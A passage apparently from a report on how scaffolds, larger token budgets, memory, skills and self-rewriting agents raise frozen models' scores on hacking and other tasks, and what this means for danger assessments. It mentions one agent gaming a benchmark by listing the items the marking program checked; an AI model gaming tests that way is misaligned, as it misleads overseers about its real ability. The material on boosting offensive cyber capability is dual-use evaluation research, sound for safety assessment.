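The scaffold added 69 points to GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score on buffer overflows and 6 points on memory corruption. It did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo on buffer overflows, because a weaker model struggles to chain the tools together. An allowance measured on one model could therefore be far too small for its successor. Adding one sentence instructing Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised its buffer overflow score after 20 tries in Naptime from 0.26 to 0.72.

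Glazunov and Brand didn't take this as a sign that the models were dangerous. The test programs were small and always contained a bug, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

The original InterCode CTF paper reported a score of 40 per cent with GPT-4 in 2023. Google DeepMind later reported 29 per cent for Gemini 1.0, and a scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 per cent in September 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then reported 95 per cent. These scores come from different models and from sets of 81 to 100 tasks, so the rise from 29 to 95 per cent doesn't measure improvement in any one frozen model.

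Palisade's own runs allow a better estimate, since they include GPT-4o in a plain scaffold on the same 85 tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 85 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain scaffold, 1 try | 26 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, plain scaffold, 10 tries | 43 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, improved scaffold, 5 tries | 79 | 92 |
| The same, with o1-preview writing the plan | 81 | 95 |

Adding a second, stronger model for planning accounts for 2 of the 55 extra tasks. The other 53 came from more tries and a better scaffold around an unchanged GPT-4o. The changes were ordinary, such as letting the agent see its full history, installing the tools it kept asking for, having it reason before acting and giving it more turns. Removing any one of them lowered the total by 3 to 8 tasks, so no single improvement explains the result. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything except the plan lowered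 the total by 10, but the agent still solved far more tasks than o1-preview, which solved 49 on one try in the plain scaffold.

The models may have seen some answers in training. When the Palisade researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got 9 right, though 7 of these may just have been easy. The researchers could not settle whether the models had memorised answers, but they believe the improvement is genuine. Memorised answers would have raised the plain agent's score too, so they probably explain only a small part of the gap.

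### Success rates and the token budget

The experiments described so far varied the scaffold or the number of attempts. Since late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also varied how many tokens an agent may use on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests that the institute ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and let the agent summarise its older history so that it could keep working. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token budget cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

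The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30 per cent at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the danger threshold were 20 per cent, an assessor who tested only at 2 million tokens would report a margin of 15 points, but at this rate the model would reach the threshold at about 14 million tokens.

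McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern with more models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* analysed ten models on 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task, and the agent was told whether its flag was right. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two levelled off, the oldest because it could not get further and the newest, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because it was already completing most of the steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit when AISI tested it in April.

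AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 per cent from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in network attacks of this kind. The person running the agent needed no particular skill to get these gains. A larger budget therefore differs from the scaffolds in Anthropic's old definition of widely accessible techniques, which a small group may or may not have been able to build.

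A low token budget also makes agents fail the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week of work. No model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80 per cent success, from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the threshold were 8 hours, the same model would be two doublings below it on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger.

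AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit for some of its tests because the latest models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, and because a common limit makes models comparable. As with ARC Prize's Standard harness, a setting that works well for ranking models can be bad for measuring how close a model is to being dangerous.

The token limit also affects estimates of how quickly new models improve. AISI found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at the lower limit. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days at the lower limit. These figures compare successive models, so they don't measure how much a frozen model gains. They still matter for the re-assessment trigger, because a developer who bases its testing interval on the slower trend will test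 too rarely.

Assessors can get most of this gain on the day of the test for about $10 a run, so it is mainly capability that testers missed. But the gain can grow as tokens get cheaper. If token prices fell tenfold before the next assessment, the same money would buy 3.3 more doublings of the token budget, or about 18 points at the rate in AISI's example. Since the scores had not levelled off, an assessment can state a margin only for a given budget, and the sensible choice is what a realistic attacker could afford at the end of the period the assessment covers.

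AISI cautions that it cannot say precisely how much of the effect comes from the scaffold and how much from the model, and that it ran too few attempts to determine the success rates exactly.

### Biology and AI research

None of the studies described here measures how much a fixed model improves at biological weapons work or AI research with a given budget. There is therefore least evidence on later gains for two of the most serious thresholds that developers set.

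The closest results are from McFadyen and colleagues' other benchmarks. On HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations scored on doctors' criteria, raising the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points, and all six models had levelled off within the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens also added 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line, a smaller budget increase added 1.3 points. But evaluators already use large budgets for both software benchmarks, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on them by about 25 per cent.

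AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and less when feedback is missing, late or noisy. This fits a result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Letting a model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't.

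On that reasoning, gains at planning laboratory work should be smaller than in hacking, since an experiment takes days and may fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. Gains in AI research are harder to predict, because a training script gives quick feedback by running or crashing, but it may take weeks to find out whether an idea was worth testing. Both judgements are guesses based on how the tasks work, and HealthBench is a poor stand-in for weapons development. Even on HealthBench, repeated answers raised the best score by 14 points, and models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An expert who could recognise the good answer would get more out of the same frozen model than its final score on the test suggests.

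## Experiments with agents that keep memory and skills

In the hacking experiments, the advice an agent wrote after a failure applied only to that task. An agent in daily use could carry lessons from one task to the next, and an allowance has to cover the resulting gains. Since 2025 several teams have measured these gains by giving a frozen model a long series of tasks, letting it keep notes, and comparing it with the same model without notes. Most reported gains on multi-step computer tasks are between 3 and 17 percentage points. Compared with stronger baselines, the best of these methods gains about 5 to 8 points and others gain nothing.

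### From one attempt to the next

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical memory system. Suppose a customer asks an agent on a shopping website how much she spent in March.

1. **Attempt.** The agent opens her order history, adds up the March orders on the first page and reports the total. It has missed the second page.
2. **Judgement.** A model reads the record of the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. It has no answer key.
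3. **Extraction.** The model writes a short lesson with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice, in this case to check for further pages before adding anything up.
4. **Storage.** The software adds the lesson to a list.
5. **Retrieval.** When a new task arrives, the software looks for the stored experiences most similar to it and takes the lessons attached to them.
6. **Next attempt.** The software puts these lessons into the agent's instructions, and the agent starts the new task.

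The judge in step 2 was correct 72.7 per cent of the time on shopping tasks. Simulated judges that were 70 to 90 per cent accurate gave similar results, so the system tolerates a fair number of wrong verdicts. A hacking agent would rarely need a judge, because the flag shows whether it succeeded.

Other systems store programs or routines instead of advice. Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023, checked its own programs and kept the ones that worked. Agent Workflow Memory, from 2024, turned routines that recur in successful attempts at web tasks into reusable workflows. When Ouyang and colleagues also gave it failed attempts, its score on shopping tasks fell from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent. ReasoningBank's score rose from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent when it could also learn from failures.

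### Gains that the designers report

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on series of exam questions and puzzles. Each model kept a page of notes drawn from earlier questions in the same test and revised it as it went, without being told whether its answers were right. The table shows the version that also looked up the three most similar earlier questions. The middle column of scores is for a better prompt, with detailed instructions for solving problems and running Python code, but no memory.

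| Tasks | Model | Plain prompt (%) | Better prompt, no memory (%) | Better prompt and memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–24, a school mathematics competition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |
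| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering, multiple choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.2 | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

Claude's score on the mathematics competition rose by 33.9 points, of which 23.4 came from the better prompt. A careful tester would have used a good prompt anyway, so only the other 10.5 points are a gain from memory. For GPT-4o, memory added less than 1 point on the same questions and nothing on the science and engineering questions.

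The Game of 24 asks the player to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o found early on that a short Python program could try every combination, so it saved the program and reused it. Claude never stored such a method and kept doing the arithmetic by hand. If testers had told GPT-4o to write such a program, they would probably have seen most of GPT-4o's 80-point gain on the day of the test. Memory can therefore make up for poor elicitation, and assessors who have already tried the obvious tools should expect a smaller gain from memory.

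Smaller models gained less. GPT-4o-mini's score on the 30 questions of the 2024 competition fell from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent with this memory, a loss of one question. Two models built for long reasoning, o1 and DeepSeek R1, improved little or inconsistently. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' long-winded solutions, which made poor notes.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested a system (ACE) that keeps a list of lessons and adds or corrects single entries. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, file storage and other everyday apps. A baseline ReAct agent averaged 42.4 per cent. With lessons from separate training tasks, ACE reached 59.4 per cent if it could see the correct answers to those tasks and 57.2 per cent if it could not. When it started with no lessons and learned from the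 test tasks as it worked through them, it reached 56.1 per cent. The gain was 14 to 17 percentage points in all three cases.

On AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran. Without such feedback, learning can make an agent perform worse. In a test of labelling terms in financial documents, the same system's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when it learned from the test stream without seeing the correct answers, but rose to 76.7 per cent when it saw them. This matches AISI's suspicion that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work.

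ReasoningBank's main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agents learned from the test tasks as they went. Over 684 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7 to 53.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults, Flash improved from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent and Pro from 54.0 to 57.4.

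None of these agents saw the answer to a question before being scored on it, but later tasks resembled earlier ones and often took place on the same website. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test memory agents within the benchmark or field that supplied the lessons. The evidence that lessons transfer to different kinds of task is weaker. *ReasoningBank* reports a notable gain on WebArena tasks that span several websites, but there were only 29 of these, and the three models solved one, two and one more with memory than without it. Uncertainty about transfer is less reassuring in a danger assessment than elsewhere, because an attacker can choose one kind of target and practise on it.

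### Equal compute and equal retries

A memory system uses extra compute to judge attempts and write lessons, and some systems also try each task several times. A fair baseline gives the agent without memory a similar amount of compute. How much the extra compute helps this baseline depends on why the agent fails. Suppose an agent solves 40 per cent of tasks on one try. If it has the same 40 per cent chance on every task, eight independent tries will solve about 98 per cent of them. If it always solves the same 40 per cent and never the rest, eight tries add nothing, and only new knowledge can help.

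Wei and colleagues' hacking tasks were closer to the first case. Ten tries without advice from earlier failures added 22 points, and including that advice added almost nothing more. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found the opposite on up to 231 long tasks that its models usually failed. The table shows the results when each model retried after failing.

| Model | One try (%) | Second try without memory (%) | Second try with helpful memory (%) |
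|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 12.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 25.1 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1 | 14.8 | 43.2 |

Memory added 18 to 29 points more than the retry alone did. This is a favourable case because the experiment supplied memory already classed as helpful, whereas an agent that collects its own notes will also collect bad ones.

Two of the 2025 teams compared memory with repeated attempts. Suzgun and colleagues had Claude answer each competition question three times and took the most common answer. With the better prompt, this scored 33.3 per cent on the 2024 questions, no improvement on a single answer. A version with memory scored 50.0. It used about 3.7 times as many tokens as the better prompt alone, so the three votes used a roughly similar number. Ouyang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash five tries at each shopping task. Without memory, it scored 39.0 per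 cent on one try and 42.2 on the best of five. With memory, it scored 49.7 and 55.1. On that one website, most of the gain from memory therefore remained after allowing for the extra tries.

The gain did not survive a test by another team. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, ran the official versions of ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on newer models, and gave both systems the correct answers while they built their memories. They also included an agent without memory that could take 50 steps per attempt instead of 30. These are the average success rates on 764 WebArena tasks, in per cent:

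| Model | No memory | No memory, longer attempts | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0 | 41.9 | 37.1 | 39.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 43.6 |

In tests by Song and colleagues, ReasoningBank raised scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points, compared with the 4.6 to 8.3 points its designers reported on older models. Agent Workflow Memory slightly lowered every model's score. For all four models, longer attempts without memory helped more than ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank may have gained less because much of what its lessons contain is already built into newer models, or because the two teams set up their agents differently. Song and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

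Their own system, Hippo, compares several attempts at the same task. It writes a lesson only if some attempts failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons, and merges new lessons with old ones, stating when each applies. It beat the agent with longer attempts by 4.5 to 7.8 points on WebArena and by 5.9 to 7.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. These are currently the most useful figures for setting an allowance, because they cover four recent models and a fairly strong baseline. But Hippo's designers measured the gains themselves, and such figures can fall a long way when others run the tests, as ReasoningBank's did. The agent with longer attempts also had less compute than Hippo, which learns from several attempts at each task. Song and colleagues recommend direct retries as a baseline for future studies.

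Even a real gain may not come from the content of the lessons. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols and found that success did not consistently fall, including in a test of ReasoningBank. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which showing the model its recent history worked better than several purpose-built memory systems. An assessor could therefore start with the plain history, which takes almost no work to set up.

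*COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares four memory systems, giving each 6 million tokens for running tasks. This is fairer than most comparisons, but the budget excludes training done beforehand. All four systems also use memory, so the comparison cannot show whether plain retries with the same number of tokens would have done as well.

### More experience and stronger models

Gains don't grow steadily with the number of tasks, so an assessor can't simply measure the first 50 and extrapolate to a year. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) found that a small initial memory brought most of the gain and that further enlargement added less and less.

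Larger memories can also make an agent worse. Song and colleagues tested a system that kept adding lessons without merging them. Its performance rose at first but ended below that of the agent without memory. The *Always-On Agents* survey reports the same pattern for notes that a model repeatedly condenses. On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues saw a model rewriting its notes cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored without notes. Reading too many notes at once is another problem. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded more often when it retrieved up to five past records than when it retrieved up to ten or only one.

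These declines are not very reassuring, because someone who wants the strongest agent can save a copy of the notes at every stage and go back to the best one. The allowance therefore has to cover peak performance, even if an ordinary customer's agent would get worse after reaching it.

The evidence on how gains vary with model strength is mixed. Suzgun and colleagues found that small models gained little because they produced too few correct solutions to learn from. With Hippo, the strongest and weakest models on WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, both gained 8.7 points. Sol had fewer failures to begin with, so the same gain removed 24 per cent of its failures and 13 per cent of Haiku's. On SWE-bench Verified the figures were 38 and 22 per cent. These results count against the hope that better models will have less to gain from the software around them. *COUNTERMEM* warns that its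 four configurations are too few to establish any general relation, and so are Hippo's four models. The safest course is to measure the gain on the model under assessment.

### Skills that people write and skills that agents write

People can write skills for an agent, so it doesn't have to learn everything for itself. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. Each skill was a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts or examples. The skills could teach a method for a class of problems but not the answer to a particular task. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without.

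The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, a gain of 16.6 points, and all 18 combinations improved. The gains were not simply related to model strength. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest, gained 4.1 points, GLM 5.1 gained 25.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 from one of the highest starting scores. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points in a general scaffold called OpenHands and 18.2 in Claude Code. Run times hardly changed, so extra compute is unlikely to explain the improvement, but Li and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would also have helped.

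The pass rate on the seven cybersecurity tasks rose 18.9 points, from 29.5 to 48.4 per cent, compared with 11.6 points in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain to models having seen less specialised security work in training, which supports METR's warning that easy gains may remain where developers have trained a model less. The pass rate on one intrusion-detection task rose from zero to 81.5 per cent. The 14 natural science tasks gained the most, at 28.8 points, but they involve analysing data on a computer and are weak evidence of whether a model could guide laboratory work.

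These gains are larger than an average user would see, because the benchmark's organisers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference and used only skills from the top quarter for quality. Those skills averaged 10.1 on the organisers' 12-point scale, against 6.2 for published skills in general. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the gains on 84 of the tasks shrank substantially when agents had to pick the right skills from among irrelevant ones or search a collection of 34,000. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the benchmark's 87 tasks, usually because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than they needed.

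Still, the growing supply of skills complicates setting an allowance, because users of a frozen model can download skills written after it was tested. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million published skills in their 2026 snapshot, up from 37,000 that January.

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session of the model read the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with only that skill.

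| Model and scaffold | No skills (%) | Skills the agent wrote (%) | Skills people wrote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered their scores by 8 to 12 points. Li and colleagues read 12 of the records to find out why. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI records they checked for this, the agent never opened its skill. Claude Code sometimes used up its attempt writing the skill. Skills that agents did use could contain confident mistakes, such as a wrong unit conversion that made a calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, because the agent had written its skill inside the test environment and listed the items that the marking program checked.

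The loss was much smaller in an earlier edition of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports a loss of 1.3 points and calls for replication on other benchmarks. The organisers have since changed the tasks, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

The SkillsBench agents wrote instructions before attempting the task, so they had no failures to learn from and no sign of what worked. Neither edition therefore shows that agents can't learn from experience. ACE and Hippo extract lessons from real attempts, and both report gains. The loss in SkillsBench is a reason to make little allowance for agents that write their own instructions in advance, but not a reason to ignore possible gains in agents that practise first.

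### Whether an assessor could repeat this in a few days

For short tasks, an assessor could run the learning process itself. ACE needed 357 runs and about 2.6 hours to learn from AppWorld's training tasks. Its pass through the financial labelling test took about an hour and a half and cost $2.90. Methods are also becoming more efficient, which helps both assessors and anyone trying to improve a stolen model. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs.

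Gains from memory are harder to measure on long tasks because the agent has to finish one task before it can use the lesson in the next. If a hacking task takes the agent three hours, 357 runs in sequence would take about 45 days. A series of 30 tasks would take under four days, and if *Mem²Evolve* is right that a small memory brings most of the gain, that might be enough for a rough estimate of the peak. Assessors would have to run several series in parallel to tell a 5-point gain from noise. They would also need practice tasks that resemble the dangerous ones without giving away the answers.

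Skills written by people are quicker to test. Testing one model and scaffold on SkillsBench takes 522 runs, which can all be done in parallel. The slow part is getting specialists to write good skills for dangerous work, and an assessor who skips that step will miss what may be the larger gain.

In the results table, the baseline column shows what each gain is measured against, and the last column is a judgement based on the kind of work involved.

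| Study and tasks | Model | Gain in points | Strength of baseline | Resemblance to a dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +10.5 | Fairly strong: same prompt without memory | Low: exam questions |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Game of 24 | GPT-4o | +80.0 | Fairly strong, but nobody suggested the program | Low: one trick solves every puzzle |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, MMLU-Pro Engineering | GPT-4o | −0.4 | Fairly strong: same prompt without memory | Low: multiple choice |
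| ACE, AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | +13.7 to +17.1 | Weak: plain agent, no retries | Some: many steps with software tools |
| ACE, financial labelling without answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.4 | Weak: plain model | Low: labelling text |
| ReasoningBank, WebArena, designers' test | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +4.6 to +8.3 | Weak: plain agent, one try | Some: finding a way around websites |
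| ReasoningBank, WebArena, Song and colleagues' test | Four newer models | +0.2 to +1.5 | Moderate: newer models, one try | Some |
| Agent Workflow Memory, WebArena, Song and colleagues' test | Four newer models | −1.9 to −0.2 | Moderate: newer models, one try | Some |
| Hippo, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified | Four newer models | +4.5 to +7.8 | Fairly strong: longer attempts, no retries | Some: web tasks and software repair |
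| *The Compliance Trap*, long tasks | Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, Gemma 4 26B | +17.7 to +28.6 | Strong on retries, but with memory known to help | Some: many steps, frequent failure |
| SkillsBench, skills people wrote, all tasks | 18 combinations | +16.6 | Moderate: same scaffold, tasks chosen to benefit | Some: specialist work |
| SkillsBench, skills people wrote, cybersecurity | 18 combinations | +18.9 | Moderate, and only seven tasks | Fairly high: specialist security work |
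| SkillsBench, skills agents wrote in advance | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.1 to −11.5 | Moderate: same scaffold | Some: specialist work |

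## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent that keeps notes or skills still runs on software that people wrote, called its scaffold. Since 2025 several teams have let coding agents rewrite their scaffolds while the model stays frozen. Some report gains of 30 percentage points or more on standard programming tests. But the best-documented of these runs started from a very simple scaffold and finished about level with scaffolds people had already built. Runs that started from a strong scaffold gained roughly 2 to 5 points.

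### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system, which a different team from the one behind ACE built. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real AI agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on programming tasks instead.

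The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the software faults of SWE-bench Verified. It began with a single agent that had two tools, a command line and an editor that could show a whole file or overwrite a whole file. Each of 80 rounds then produced one new agent:

1. **Choose a parent.** The software keeps an archive of earlier agents and draws one at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
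2. **Diagnose a failure.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a feature request to a programmer.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. An agent that solves over 40 per cent of these and ranks in the top two gets another 140.
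5. **Archive.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight, where α is the agent's score as a fraction and n is its number of working offspring:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5. After four offspring its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of an agent with no offspring that solves 20 per cent. The search therefore keeps returning to weak agents whose descendants might do better. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents.

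The most useful edits included adding an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single passage, making several attempts at each task and having a model choose the best, and keeping a record of earlier attempts for later ones to use.

### What the run gained and what it cost

"Darwin Gödel Machine" reports that the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent as agents rewrote their own scaffold. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

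Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. When the original agent made every edit, the best result was 39.0 per cent, so about 19 of the 30 points did not depend on agents becoming better at improving themselves. The other 11 may have depended on this, but the full method also had a larger budget than the comparison run, which cost only about $10,000. A version that always built on the latest agent reached only 23.0 per cent.

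A second run used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, solving the tasks. On the 50 exercises that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. On all 225, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24. Part of the 24-point gain came from picking the agent that did best on those 50 exercises. Three repeats of the Polyglot run averaged 40.7 per cent on the same 50, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the method is fairly reliable.

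The SWE-bench result has no equivalent check on unseen tasks from the same benchmark, and o1 could read the hidden tests for each task it diagnosed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits by hand and found no memorised answers. The search tasks were also narrow. The 10 screening tasks all came from Django, a web framework, and the next 50 were half Django and half Sphinx, a documentation tool, according to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026).

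The improvements carried over between the two benchmarks to some extent. The agent found on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score and close to that of the agent found on Polyglot. The agent found on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only a small improvement over the original agent.

### How much of the gain was catching up

Assessors need the score of the best human-built scaffold available at the time to separate gains that only catch up with existing scaffolds from gains that go beyond them.

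The human-built scaffold OpenHands solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The DGM agent rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, so its entire 30-point gain was catching up with existing human-built scaffolds. The scores of human-built scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier, from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent on the full benchmark, also suggest this. So do the agent's edits, since METR's 2024 scaffolds already had file-editing tools and a second model that chose among several proposals.

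Some of the gain on Polyglot was probably beyond what existing scaffolds could achieve. The DGM agent far surpassed Aider, a human-built coding agent whose developer had tested it against Polyglot for over a year. But Zhang and colleagues chose Aider as a representative agent and did not show that it was the best scaffold available for o3-mini.

As with the HAL scores, the allowance depends on the scaffold the tester uses. Covering the gain in the SWE-bench run would have taken an allowance of 30 points if the model had been tested in the bare scaffold, but almost none if it had been tested in OpenHands. Part of the gain from Wei and colleagues' workflow search also came from starting with a weak scaffold.

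An agent that only catches up with human engineers can still be dangerous. Skilled engineers have spent years on scaffolds for repairing software, and anyone can download them. If nobody has published a good scaffold for some harmful task, an automatic search could build one for $22,000 without a team of engineers. The DGM result suggests that such a search can do roughly as well as good engineers, at least where a computer can score every attempt.

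### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports a similar gain for less money. In each round, the best agent so far reads the results of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and implements it. Agents are ranked by a measure that gives half its weight to the test score and a quarter each to cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so 53 per cent is again about level with the best human-built scaffold for that model.

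The same 50 tasks guided the search and supplied the final score. Scores varied a lot, with three successive versions at 44, 27 and 53 per cent. With 50 tasks and a true success rate near a half, chance alone typically moves a score by about 7 points, so the highest of 16 measurements is probably somewhat too high. The last version scored 51 per cent. The starting score may also have been artificially low, because the software cancelled any attempt that ran longer than five minutes.

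The agents improved little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. o3-mini alone scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two tests, an average of 83. The starting agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged 76. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's crude reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this a critical negative result. The result fits the view that scaffolds add less to better models, at least on short questions.

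### Successors in 2026

Later systems mainly changed how the search chooses agents and what information the editor sees. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites an HGM score of 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which is not comparable with the DGM result because the two runs used different models. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the agent edit the procedure that produces the edits, which the DGM kept fixed, and applies the method beyond coding.

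In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share what they have learned. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists the method's result as 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. This is better evidence than a score on the tasks used to choose the agents, because *Group-Evolving Agents* chose the two best agents on at most 60 tasks and then tested them on all 500.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest results on unseen tasks. An HGM edit responds to one failed attempt. The paper's system, MGM, can also show the editor the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The idea is that a fault that appears in several records probably lies in the scaffold rather than in one task. HGM and MGM each had 200 task attempts and 24 self-edits, and both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model.

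| Tasks | Original scaffold (%) | HGM (%) | MGM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, about 60 search tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, about 60 search tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, unseen, scaffold found on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, unseen, scaffold found on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

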